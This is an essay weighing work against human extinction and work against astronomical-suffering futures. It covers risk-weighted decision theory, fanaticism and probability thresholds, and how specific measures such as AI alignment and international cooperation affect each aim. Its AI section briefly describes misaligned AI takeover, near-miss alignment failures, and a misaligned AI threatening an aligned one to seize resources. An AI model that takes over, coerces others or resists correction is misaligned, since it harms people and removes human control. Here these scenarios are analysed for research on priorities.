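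They prefer a method that gives every view the same variance, so that values are equally spread out on each view over some fixed set of possible outcomes. This prevents any view from having higher stakes than the others in general. Under their numerical assumptions, the safety-focused option then comes out slightly ahead of the other. The best feasible future is worth more on the view with no limits than on the bounded views, both with equal variances and when gaps are matched in pairs. They therefore suggest that this view should have the most influence, at least when all the options are better than extinction. But they also mention the reply that someone who didn't know what the universe is like might want the view with no limits to have most of its influence in worlds where people can create far more value than in ours, which would leave it with little influence here.

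The upside-focused option's large advantage in the last row also depends on assuming that, without limits, the best and worst futures are equally far from zero. If k has some other value on that view and the worst future stays at −10,000, the best feasible future is worth 10,000/k, and the upside-focused option stays ahead only if k is below about 3.2. MacAskill has himself argued for an asymmetry between the very worst and the very best worlds. If the two futures contained equal amounts of suffering and happiness, his moral weights of four to ten would put k above that threshold, and the safety-focused option would be ahead again.

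Lexical views are harder to include in any such average, because they assign no finite value to the worst future. In a forum comment, MacAskill describes a choice between preventing a one in a trillion trillion trillion chance that one person will have a life of suffering and guaranteeing a trillion lives of bliss. A lexical view implies that one should prevent the tiny chance of suffering. MacAskill thinks this is the wrong choice, and he doubts that such a view holds up under moral uncertainty. If the view entered the average with infinite weight, the slightest credence in it would settle every decision that affected the probability of extreme suffering. To avoid that, anyone with some credence in it must cap its influence, and the cap then determines how much the worst futures count.

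## Risk aversion and very small probabilities

Someone could weigh happiness and suffering equally, set no limit on how good or bad a future can be, and still give the worst futures more weight than an expected value calculation would, because she is averse to risk. The asymmetry would come from her theory of choice under uncertainty, not from her theory of value.

Expected utility theory works like expected value, except that it averages a number called utility. If utility is just the value of the future, gains and losses of the same size count equally. A cautious person can make utility rise more slowly than value, but this has much the same effects as a limit on value.

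Pettigrew gives the everyday example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49, while at another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49, yet it seems quite rational for her to choose the first.

### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility permits Sheila's choice. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets out the calculation as a climb from the worst outcome. Start with the utility of that outcome, then add each step up to a better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. For three outcomes, from worst to best, the formula is

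u₁ + r(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

The risk function r gives an improvement with probability p a weight of r(p). It never falls as p rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², every uncertain improvement gets less weight than its probability, so a 50% chance gets a weight of 25%.

Take the philanthropist's three futures again, with k at 5. The bad future is worth −5 and has a probability of 0.08, extinction is worth 0 and has a probability of 0.20, and the good future is worth 1 and has a probability of 0.72. The expected value is +0.32. With r(p) = p², the risk-weighted value is

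−5 + 0.92² × 5 + 0.72² × 1 ≈ −0.25.

Certain extinction is worth 0 on either calculation, so a risk-averse philanthropist ranks it above the gamble. This ranking requires k to exceed 9 without risk aversion, but only about 3.4 with r(p) = p².

It doesn't follow that she should oppose work against extinction. The next table gives the value, in thousandths, of her three projects. Project A prevents extinction, B shifts some probability from the bad future to extinction, and C shifts it from the bad future to the good one.

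| k | A, expected value | A, risk-weighted | B, expected value | B, risk-weighted | C, expected value | C, risk-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 11.2 | 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.8 | 5 | 9.2 | 6 | 10.6 |
| 8 | 1 | −1.7 | 8 | 14.7 | 9 | 16.2 |

At k = 5, A is still worth doing, even though certain extinction would be better than the present gamble. Certain extinction would remove the risk, but a slightly higher chance of extinction leaves most of the risk in place and makes the good future less likely. Certain survival, at −0.14, also ranks above the present gamble. Risk aversion has more effect on how the projects compare. C is worth 1.5 times as much as A in expected value, but 2.8 times as much once she weights for risk. This favours targeted measures, which are actions chosen because they make the worst futures less likely or less bad.

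### Pettigrew's argument about hastening extinction

Pettigrew argues that a small increase in the probability of extinction can be better than a small decrease. He imagines a donor choosing between the Happy Future Fund, which works to prevent extinction, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity. One unit of value is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure. The long futures in his example last a billion years, with ten billion people alive at a time.

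| Future | Value | Probability | Weight if r(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 0.99 | About 0.985 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 0.01 | About 0.015 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

A donation to the Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and a donation to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other futures adjust in proportion. The first donation gains about a billion units of expected value and the second loses about as much, because the miserable future is as bad as the happy one is good, but a hundred times less likely.

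A donor with r(p) = p^1.5 ranks the charities in the opposite order. She is only moderately risk-averse, since she would value an even chance of seeing 100 new birds about as much as a guarantee of seeing 35. But the long happy future is very unlikely, so her risk function divides its weight by more than 300, while raising the weight of the miserable future by half. As a result, misery gets nearly five times the weight of happiness.

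Pettigrew found that varying the probability of extinction or the size of the donation's effect did not change the ranking. The ranking is more sensitive to how good the happy future is. If art, science and other achievements made that future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, this donor would prefer the Happy Future Fund. With an exponent of 1.6, the threshold rises to about eight times. The ranking can also change if both charities spend part of the money on improving whatever future people have. At an exponent of 1.5, a small improvement is then enough to put the Happy Future Fund ahead, though more risk-averse donors would need a larger one.

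The probability of the happy future matters even more. With Pettigrew's numbers, the ranking reverses at an exponent of about 1.4. If the happy future instead had a 50% chance and the miserable one 0.5%, the happy future would still be a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but the ranking would reverse only if the exponent exceeded about 7.7. A person who thinks a wonderful future is fairly likely can therefore be quite risk-averse and still want humanity to survive.

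Pettigrew's second argument is for people who aren't risk-averse themselves. A climber roped to seven others she is leading must decide, without consulting them, whether to risk a dangerous stretch. Three of the eight would rather turn back and five would go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and infers that anyone whose choice might harm others should use a weighted average of the risk functions of the people affected, with extra weight for the cautious. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so even a donor who isn't risk-averse might have to choose as if they were.

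He doesn't ask anyone to redirect their donations. He says he doesn't know what to conclude, and that many readers will take the result as a reason to reject the moral assumptions behind it.

### Whose attitude to risk, and what to do about it

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that even a person who wants above all to avoid a long miserable future needn't hasten extinction. She could work directly on the causes of such a future, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever her attitude to risk, a given reduction in the probability of misery is better if it makes a decent future more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. They add that people are very unlikely to die out voluntarily, and that attempts to cause extinction by other means could easily leave survivors in a more violent and less cooperative world, which would make a miserable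 future more likely.

They also doubt that the climbing case shows what Pettigrew thinks it does. A simpler explanation is that the leader shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. The same principle explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient is.

Future people raise a further difficulty, because our choices affect which people will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman who can have a child in her twenties who would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or a different child in her thirties who would be sure to have a satisfactory one. The first child would grow up cautious and the second would love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have made the other choice.

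Mogensen has a related objection. Suppose two people each hold a gamble that depends on which ticket is drawn, and both would like to swap gambles. The swap might leave their total winnings the same whichever ticket is drawn, and change only who gets what. Pettigrew's method applies a shared risk function to the total, so it ranks the two arrangements equally even though both people prefer the swap. Mogensen concludes that respecting people's attitudes means evaluating each person's prospects first and then combining the results. But this doesn't work for people who might never exist, because they have no level of welfare in outcomes where they don't exist.

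Pettigrew answers that only the choice of risk function has to be justifiable to the people affected, because the theory of value settles the rest. Mogensen doubts that this would satisfy two people whose shared preference the decision-maker had ignored. These objections don't apply to someone who is risk-averse on her own account, so they weaken Pettigrew's second argument more than his first.

Buchak's theory also has some odd implications about waiting. In another case from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, there is a 30% chance that civilisations on two planets both become dystopias and a 70% chance that both become utopias. Humanity controls one planet. It can die out now, or wait for technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent civilisation on the other planet as well. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. With r(p) = p², a risk-averse planner would rather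 have both planets empty than let both gambles run. Yet dying out now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, although waiting halves the chance of a dystopia on the other planet, from 30% to 15%. Waiting scores worse because it also halves the chance of a utopia, and under this risk function that reduces the weight on the utopia by more than the weight on the dystopia. A special concern about suffering would favour waiting, so it is different from risk aversion.

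### When a minute chance decides everything

Another reason to depart from expected value, besides risk aversion, is that if value has no limit, a minute probability of an extreme outcome can outweigh anything likely. Philosophers call accepting this "fanaticism", a term unrelated to ideological fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) defines it as the view that, for any probability above zero, however tiny, and any modest benefit, some benefit is so large that the tiny chance of it is better than the modest benefit for certain.

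In his example, a donor has $2,000. She can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research on running minds on an exotic form of matter in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives, so it has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

The same reasoning applies to the worst futures. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) states the view for both extremes, so that people should make significant sacrifices to very slightly lower the chance of extreme disasters or raise the chance of extreme goods. Suppose someone believes there is a one in 10³⁰ chance of a hell worth −10⁴⁰. This subtracts 10¹⁰ from the expected value of the future, far more than a good future worth 1 could add. But a one in 10³¹ chance of a paradise worth 10⁴² adds 10¹¹, ten times as much as the hell subtracts.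 If she lowers her estimate of the paradise's probability to one in 10³³, the hell dominates instead. She could not have evidence that settles which of these probabilities is right. Fanaticism alone therefore gives the worst futures no priority over the best.

Risk-weighting doesn't remove the problem, because a large enough prize can still make up for any reduction in the weight of a tiny probability, as *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) points out. But it does treat gains and losses unequally. With r(p) = p², a one in a million chance of a gain beats a sure gain of 1 only if it is larger than 10¹², rather than the 10⁶ needed without risk-weighting. A one in a million chance of a loss is worse than a sure loss of 1 once it is larger than about 500,000. A person who is both risk-averse and fanatical will therefore be far more willing to pursue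 tiny reductions in the chance of hell than tiny increases in the chance of paradise.

### Why fanaticism is hard to avoid

Beckstead and Thomas tell a story about a dying man who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then keeps offering exchanges that each multiply the reward by ten and its probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the man has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and he dies that night.

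Each exchange looked sensible, but the series as a whole looks mad. There are only three possible responses. The first is to accept the final ticket, as reckless theories require. The second is to refuse some exchange, as timid theories require, which means that at some point no increase in the reward, however large, makes up for a tiny loss of probability. The third is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

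Timidity also has drawbacks. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a mechanism will operate and save 1,000 lives. Now change the mechanism so that, if it operates, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999. This is clearly an improvement, and so is a further change that raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After a thousand such changes, the mechanism has a 99% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives if it operates, and a 1% chance of saving nobody. A timid theory may have to hold that this is no better than the original, because the overall chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%.

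Recklessness and timidity can also apply to suffering. Someone reckless about suffering would accept many years of it for certain to avoid a minute chance of sufficiently many more. Someone timid about it would choose a risk of a much longer ordeal over a slightly higher risk of a much shorter one. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments against timidity are especially strong when applied to suffering, since further years of misery don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. That makes it harder to dismiss a tiny chance of vast suffering than a tiny chance of vast happiness.

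Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he finds the alternatives worse. He distrusts the intuition against it, citing experiments in which people treated a 1% chance of permanent harm from an operation as no risk. He also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must let her choices depend on events she can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2023) defends this argument against objections from Russell and Goodsell.

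The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the devil's offers in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024). He argues that when decision theory leads to paradox, people can set it aside without being irrational. This avoids the devil's last ticket but gives no guidance on how much to spend on preventing an unlikely hell.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another proposal is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero, which can remove the worst futures from consideration altogether. In Pettigrew's example, the long happy future has a probability of one in 100,000 and the long miserable one has a probability of one in ten million. A threshold of one in a million would keep the happy future and remove the miserable one, even though the miserable one would otherwise subtract 10¹² from the expected value, ten times as much as the mediocre future adds.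 A threshold of one in 10,000 would remove both, and one in 100 million would keep both. Whether there is any case for targeted measures therefore depends on the choice of threshold.

The rule's results also depend on how people divide up the possibilities. If ten kinds of hell each have a probability of one in ten million, none of them passes a threshold of one in two million, but "some kind of hell" does. Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful version, called tail discounting, which gives only tie-breaking weight to the most extreme outcomes at each end. It uses the probability that things will turn out at least this badly, so splitting hell into kinds makes no difference. But the bad tail still counts only as a tie-breaker if its total probability is below the threshold.

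Advocates of a threshold sometimes argue that nobody can calculate with unlimited precision, so a decision-maker may round a tiny probability down to zero. Wilkinson replies that the same tolerance would have to apply at the threshold. A decision-maker who may ignore a probability just below it may also ignore one slightly above it, and by repeating this step could ignore every probability.

Another defence is that a person lives only once and can't rely on long shots paying off on average. Wilkinson finds this more convincing for selfish choices than for moral ones, because many people make moral choices and some of their long shots may succeed. That reply is weaker when the long shot is preventing a single permanent hell, because humanity may have only one future.

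A probability threshold needn't weaken the case for targeted measures if it applies to the outcomes themselves and someone thinks hell is fairly likely. The 8% chance in the philanthropist's example is above any sensible threshold. If the threshold instead applies to the difference an individual makes, it could also rule out most work on extinction, because few donors can expect to change the probability of extinction by even one in a million.

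### Wanting to make a difference

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, distinguishes three kinds of risk aversion in its series *Causes and Uncertainty*: aversion to bad outcomes, to making no difference (or making things worse), and to probabilities with little evidence behind them.

Its models of the first kind included Buchak's theory and weighted-linear utility theory, which reduces the weight of very large gains. Aversion to bad outcomes made work on existential risk more attractive and projects with a tiny chance of astronomical benefits less attractive. The first result seems to contradict Pettigrew, but whether risk aversion favors preventing extinction depends on which outcome is the worst. Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction, valued at 0, and an 80% chance of a good future, valued at 1. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage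 point is then worth 0.010 in expected value and about 0.016 under Buchak's theory with r(p) = p². If a miserable future is also possible, extinction is no longer the worst case, and risk aversion can count against preventing extinction.

Someone averse to making no difference applies her risk aversion to the difference her action makes. With k at 5, A has a 0.9% chance of turning extinction into a good future, a gain of 1, and a 0.1% chance of turning it into a bad one, a loss of 5. Otherwise it changes nothing. With r(p) = p², A scores about −0.0099, so she would rather do nothing. B and C can't make things worse in this example, and score 0.000005 and 0.000006. She therefore prefers targeted measures to preventing extinction, but values them barely more than doing nothing.

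The credit shrinks further at a realistic scale. Suppose a donation has a one in 10¹⁵ chance of sparing 10³² people from misery. In expectation it helps 10¹⁷ people. If the donor squares the probability, the donation is worth only as much as helping 100 people for sure, and a project that reliably helped a thousand people to the same extent would be better. Rethink Priorities likewise found that this kind of aversion tends to favour helping people over shrimps, which may not be sentient, and existing people over people who might never exist.

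Such a donor may be putting her own role ahead of the result. If 10¹⁵ people each funded a different project of this kind, and the projects' chances were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. But if they all reasoned as she does, each would decline because her own project would almost certainly achieve nothing.

### Deep uncertainty about long-run effects

All these calculations need a number for each probability, which people often can't give. Someone averse to this kind of ambiguity prefers bets whose odds she knows, and Rethink Priorities notes that she will penalise any action whose value varies widely across plausible estimates. This usually counts against work on the far future.

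The penalty needn't favour preventing extinction over targeted measures. Suppose k is 5 and the bad share q could plausibly be anywhere between 0.1% and 30%. A is then worth between −0.008 and 0.0099, so it could do either harm or good. If C moves between 0.00001 and 0.004 of probability from the bad future to the good one, it is worth between 0.00006 and 0.024. A person who judges each project by its worst plausible estimate would choose C, provided she is sure that C can't backfire.

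Uncertainty also matters to people who simply maximise expected value. Rethink Priorities estimated how uncertainty grows over time and showed why someone who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule may put less and less weight on longer-term estimates. In a simple case, she first expects a project to have no effect on average, then sees a noisy estimate of its effect. She should halve the estimate if the noise has the same variance as her initial uncertainty, and divide it by 100 if the noise has 99 times that variance. An estimate of effects a million years away could need a much larger correction than one for the next decade.

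This correction affects the two kinds of work differently. Preventing extinction is more likely to make a lasting difference, because extinction is permanent, but it is uncertain whether that difference is good. A targeted measure has a clearer aim, but its effects may fade, and it may backfire, as a world government would if a tyrant took control of it.

Suppose C either works as planned or does equally large harm. With k at 5, C is worth 0.006 if it works and −0.006 if it backfires. A is worth 0.004 if q is 10%. The philanthropist should choose C only if she is more than about 83% confident that it will help.

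## Which measures serve both aims and which pull apart

A project that prevents extinction can both lower and raise the chance of a terrible future. It may remove a possible cause of one, such as a world war. But it also keeps civilisation going for longer, so there is more time in which things could go terribly wrong.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much the extra time can matter. In each period, civilisation has a small chance of dying out and a chance one twentieth as large of falling into astronomical suffering, and both outcomes are permanent. One of them eventually happens, and the probability that it is suffering is 1 in 21, or 4.8%. Halving the chance of extinction in every period raises that probability to 1 in 11, or 9.1%, because civilisation is exposed to the same risk of suffering for longer. Halving the chance of suffering in every period instead lowers the probability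 from 4.8% to 2.4%.

The model leaves out the main reason for wanting to survive, which is that civilisation might reach lasting safety. Suppose that in each period it is 80 times as likely to settle permanently into a good state as to fall into astronomical suffering. The final outcomes are then:

| Work done | Extinction | Lasting good state | Astronomical suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 79.2% | 0.99% |
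| Halve the chance of extinction in each period | 11.0% | 87.9% | 1.10% |
| Halve the chance of suffering in each period | 19.9% | 79.6% | 0.50% |

Work to prevent extinction now adds 8.7 percentage points to the chance of a good future and only 0.11 to the chance of astronomical suffering. It does more good than harm unless astronomical suffering is more than 80 times as bad as a good future is good (k > 80). If the same work also made suffering 10% less likely in each period, its two effects on suffering would cancel out. Without the possibility of lasting safety, it would have to make suffering 50% less likely for the effects to cancel out.

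### Preventing pandemics and nuclear war

Preventing pandemics and nuclear war makes extinction less likely and keeps good futures possible. The effect on very bad futures is harder to judge. The analysis that described the four futures, from business as usual to astronomical paradise, examines this effect for people with downside-focused views. If humanity never settles space, it can hardly cause suffering on a cosmic scale. It might fail to relieve suffering elsewhere, but this seems a smaller worry because the universe looks empty. Downside-focused people therefore have more to lose than to gain from space settlement.

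However, even a very large pandemic or nuclear war would probably leave survivors. The writer estimates an 80–93% chance that such a catastrophe would only delay the settlement of space. In those cases, preventing it means that our civilisation settles space instead of one rebuilt by the survivors' descendants. If the rebuilt civilisation would have worse values or more hostile relations between states, preventing the catastrophe could make astronomical suffering less likely.

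Let d be the chance that a catastrophe would only delay civilisation, and suppose that a rebuilt civilisation would be R times as likely as ours to cause astronomical suffering. Preventing the catastrophe then reduces the chance of such suffering if d × R is greater than 1. If d is 80%, R must be above 1.25, and if d is 93%, R must be above about 1.08.

The writer thinks R is probably above 1 but tentatively judges that it isn't high enough to make preventing extinction from causes other than AI promising for downside-focused people, and that such work may even do harm by their standards. The judgement is close, because someone who thought a rebuilt civilisation would be 30% more dangerous than ours would reach the opposite conclusion, and nobody can estimate R that precisely. Survivors might have worse politics, for example, but without cheap fossil fuels they might also take longer to build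 advanced AI and so have more time to mature first. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written discussion on the EA Forum, OscarD was just as unsure how a severe pandemic would affect future values, since it could finish off liberal democratic institutions or frighten the survivors into lasting cooperation.

Helping civilisation recover from a collapse looks somewhat worse to downside-focused people, because it makes settlement more likely in the cases where R applies. But real projects rarely have only that effect. For example, some researchers work on foods that people could produce after a disaster had ruined ordinary farming. These foods might only speed up a recovery that would have happened anyway. One commenter argued that they would mainly prevent a collapse, so less of its brutality would influence the AI systems that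 people built later.

### AI alignment

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. A pandemic that killed everyone could leave the universe empty, but a misaligned superintelligence would probably settle space itself, since almost any large goal is easier to achieve with more resources. Alignment work therefore affects how space is settled, and a downside-focused person has to ask whether an aligned or a misaligned AI would lead to more suffering.

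One writer on downside-focused views expects a future with misaligned AI to contain more suffering than one with aligned AI. An AI indifferent to suffering would accept any amount of it for the slightest advantage, while one that cared would give up some efficiency to avoid it, perhaps by running fewer or less detailed simulations.

The main danger is a near miss, in which alignment almost succeeds:

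- The AI does what its makers want, but they follow a hateful ideology, or they give everyone a vast share of the cosmos to use as they like, including a few sadists.
- People fix a definition of suffering too early, and it leaves out some kinds of mind, such as simple digital ones that resemble insects.
- An AI that should create as many happy minds as possible creates the minds but gets the happiness wrong.
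- A misaligned AI threatens to cause suffering in order to make an aligned one surrender its resources.

Most failed attempts at alignment would probably produce no more suffering than an AI with a random goal, but the worst could produce far more. Suppose a misaligned AI creates 1 unit of suffering and an aligned one creates 0.1. If alignment work turns one in ten of the futures it changes into near misses and the rest into successes, it reduces expected suffering as long as a near miss creates less than 9.1 units. If only one in a hundred is a near miss, the limit is 90.1 units. Precautions against near misses, such as keeping AI systems open to correction, can determine whether the work is worthwhile.

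The writer judges alignment work to be about neutral or slightly good for downside-focused people if those who do it pay little attention to the worst failures, and very good if they pay close attention. Upside-focused people have less reason to worry about near misses because they gain so much from success. But most of them would still welcome precautions against near misses, since a method that fails safely is useful to anyone working on an unfamiliar problem.

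### Cooperation, concern and control

International cooperation could prevent wars and a rushed race to build AI. For this reason, the same writer considers AI policy and strategy especially good from every perspective, and recommends that people suited to such work give it very high priority. The main worry is that cooperation might produce a world government that a tyrant could capture, so the form cooperation takes matters.

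In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, Knutsson (2025) considers conflict perhaps the most prominent risk factor for astronomical suffering. He suggests helping the victims of wars of aggression in ways that also strengthen their ability to defend themselves. Such help would relieve suffering now and may discourage later wars by making aggression less rewarding. It could backfire if it drew a nuclear power into the war.

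Widening moral concern has little direct effect on extinction. Its main benefit is that a civilisation that cares about all sentient beings is less likely to neglect billions of animals or digital workers. But people can mean very different things by moral improvement. Knutsson recommends compassion, fairness and caution, which nearly everyone could support. He also recommends the attitude that there are already enough people and that a planet without sentient beings is fine. People with that attitude would be less likely to fill the galaxy with either misery or happiness, and a galaxy full of happiness is what upside-focused people most want.

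Lock-in, the point at which values or institutions become practically permanent, matters to both sides. At the symposium Tremlett hosted, MacAskill said he thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely. He also said that the case for improving values depends on lock-in, because otherwise the improvement may fade.

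Delaying lock-in gives people more time to notice mistakes, but it also leaves them exposed to other dangers for longer. Suppose that, in the model with lasting safety, a delay halves the chance per period of settling into either the good state or the suffering one. The final chance of extinction rises from 20% to 33%, while the good outcome falls from 79% to 66% and the suffering outcome from 0.99% to 0.83%. That is slightly better for someone who cares only about suffering and much worse for almost everyone else. A delay serves both aims only if people use the time to reduce the other dangers or to make a good lock-in more likely. Greg Colbourn, who thinks there is a 90% chance that misaligned AI will wipe out all life on Earth this century without a global moratorium, would say that a halt to AI development would meet this condition.

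Improving lock-in avoids the drawbacks of waiting but raises the question of who decides what counts as an improvement. Tyler John, a philanthropic adviser, told the symposium that attempts to change the long-term future are roughly power grabs by people with particular values, though he admitted this was cynical and oversimplified. People may find it easier to agree on rules against cruelty than on a detailed picture of utopia. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, doubts that people will come to share one morality but still expects growing agreement that unnecessary suffering is worth preventing when doing so requires little sacrifice.

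Keeping malevolent people from power makes several kinds of disaster less likely, because a sadistic or reckless ruler might start a war or run a permanent tyranny. Proposals for doing this range from political safeguards to genetic selection against traits such as psychopathy. Political safeguards are much less controversial, but a government that claimed to screen out dangerous personalities could use the screening against its opponents.

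In the table below, a minus sign means the measure makes an outcome less likely, and a plus sign means more likely. The word after each sign shows how confident the judgement is. These judgements are based on the arguments above, since nobody has measured any of the effects on very bad futures.

| Measure | Human extinction | Good futures | Very bad futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing pandemics and nuclear war | − high | + medium | + or −, low |
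| Helping civilisation recover from collapse | − medium | + low | + low |
| AI alignment without precautions against near misses | − medium | + medium | − low |
| AI alignment with such precautions | − medium | + medium | − medium |
| International cooperation | − medium | + medium | − medium |
| Widening moral concern | Little effect, medium | + medium | − medium |
| Delaying lock-in | + low | + or −, low | − low |
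| Improving lock-in | Little effect, low | + low | − low |
| Keeping malevolent people from power | − medium | + medium | − medium |

### A limit on measures against extinction

For someone who maximises expected value, a project that slightly raises the risk of severe suffering on a large scale can still be worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good future enough. Knutsson disagrees, and thinks measures to prevent extinction should generally be limited to those that reduce that risk or at least don't increase it.

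Knutsson's argument comes from the ethics of risk, which asks when people may expose others to danger. Someone driving a badly injured person to hospital may speed a little, even though this slightly endangers pedestrians. Driving that way only to intensify a passenger's pleasure would be much harder to justify. He calls a benefit "pure" if it doesn't reduce anything bad, and he thinks it especially wrong to risk great harm to some people for the pure benefit of others.

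He thinks that trying to fill the future with happiness involves this kind of risk. The people who would suffer in a terrible future can't consent to it. They also aren't the people who would be happy in a good one, since two such different histories would produce different individuals. So nobody can tell the victims that they had a fair chance of happiness. If present people want humanity to continue partly for their own sake, they are also imposing a risk on others for their own benefit.

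Preventing extinction doesn't only create pure benefits, however, because it can save billions of people from dying. Knutsson accepts this, and says that we should treat those deaths like deaths in any other disaster, without giving them extra weight on the grounds that nobody is left afterwards. But this makes the limit hard to apply strictly, because ordinary medicine also keeps alive people who may have descendants, some of whom may suffer terribly. A rule against any measure that increases the risk might therefore forbid saving lives in hospitals. The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and Knutsson also mentions that failing to create people may count less, morally, than exposing them to danger.

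A set of projects can respect the limit even if one of them would break it alone. Action A, which prevents extinction, breaks the limit because it adds 0.001 to the probability of the bad future. Action C moves 0.001 of probability from the bad future to the good one. If the philanthropist funds both, the probability of extinction falls by 0.010, the probability of the good future rises by 0.010 and the probability of the bad future stays the same.

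### The case for one programme

If the measures that matter most serve both aims, organising two movements around them may waste effort. One contributor to *Existential Choices Debate Week*, the EA Forum's page for its March 2025 debate, thought that projects with mixed purposes offered more leverage for improving the future than projects that did little to make survival more likely. In *jackva's quick takes*, another forum user questioned the point of the debate, since few measures predictably serve only one aim. Arguing in public about how to trade off extinction against other losses could also put off potential allies.

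When a participant in Tremlett's symposium asked what people would do differently if they changed their minds, OscarD found it surprisingly hard to think of important examples. A more careful transition to superintelligent AI would reduce the risk of extinction and also make human takeovers and suffering digital minds less likely. But OscarD did find that work on controlling AI systems looks especially promising if the priority is preventing extinction, while prioritizing a better future means giving more attention to the rights of digital minds and less to asteroids and supervolcanoes.

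A shared programme would also have wide support. MacAskill pointed out that the US government values reducing its citizens' risk of death at about $10 million per statistical life. At that rate, a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country is worth over a trillion dollars to Americans. He doesn't expect anyone to spend that much, but thinks the trillion-dollar figure shows how much people would want to prevent such disasters once they took them seriously. Two other participants doubted this, because officials use the $10 million figure to compare small safety measures and never meant it to apply to the end of the world.

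Another argument relies on the hope that wiser descendants would choose not to settle space if doing so would be bad. Some people conclude that even a small credence in upside-focused views, perhaps between 1% and 20%, is enough to make survival the priority.

The downside-focused reply is that this protects against suffering only where protection is least needed. If careful, compassionate people control the future, they will already have avoided most of the terrible outcomes. Most expected suffering comes from futures in which such people lose control before they can act on what they have learned. The argument still has some weight on this view, because careful people could discover new reasons for or against settling space, and some risk of suffering would remain even under their control.

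### The case for specialists

The wide support for preventing extinction can also be a reason to work on something else. OscarD suggested that a broad coalition makes preventing extinction easier but leaves efforts to change future values more neglected. MacAskill agreed and thought the neglect mattered more. Very few people care how anyone uses resources outside the solar system, or whether a misaligned AI would create a slightly better or worse future. He recalled that ten years earlier, work on AI takeover had seemed hopelessly speculative, with almost nowhere to spend money, but became practical after some years of research. Work on the worst futures might develop similarly, though MacAskill was mainly talking about making good futures better.

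Specialists may also need to study different dangers. Someone trying to prevent human extinction has little reason to ask how an aligned AI would respond to threats, or which digital minds can suffer. Even when both sides work on alignment, they will want to stop at different points. Suppose safety work has already cut the chance of a hell to one in a thousand, and a further project would cut it to one in ten thousand, raising the chance of a good future by the same amount. With k at 1, the project is worth 0.0018 of a good future. With k at 1,000, it is worth about 0.9. An upside-focused researcher would probably move on to another problem, while a downside-focused one would consider the remaining risk as important as anything in the field.

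The case for specialist work depends on how likely and how bad the outcomes are and how well the work prevents them, as well as on how neglected it is. In one online exchange, a participant guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than existential risks and that the available measures against them were perhaps ten times less effective. If so, an s-risk would have to be more than 1,000 times as bad as an existential catastrophe for direct work on it to be the better choice. But the same participant thought that research into s-risks was much more promising than any known direct measure, and that it probably deserved some funding even from people who weigh happiness and suffering in the usual way.

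### How definitions affected the 2025 debate

In 2025, people debated the statement that an extra worker or donor would do more good by making "our extinction" less likely than by improving the futures in which we survive. A footnote defined "our" as all intelligent life that originates on Earth. MacAskill warned that many people would misunderstand this. If an AI kills everyone and builds its own civilisation, humans are extinct but intelligent life from Earth is not, so under this definition most AI safety work counts as improving the futures in which "we" survive. He proposed four categories instead: making sure there is a future at all, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and making human-controlled futures more likely.

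The participants' estimates differed so widely largely because they used different definitions. One thought the chance of total extinction this century was much less than 1%, reasoning that even an AI catastrophe would leave AIs behind. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return this century at about 1–5%. Colbourn's 90% included AI takeover, because he doubted that the AIs would be conscious or matter morally. Two people with the same fears about AI could therefore vote on opposite sides.

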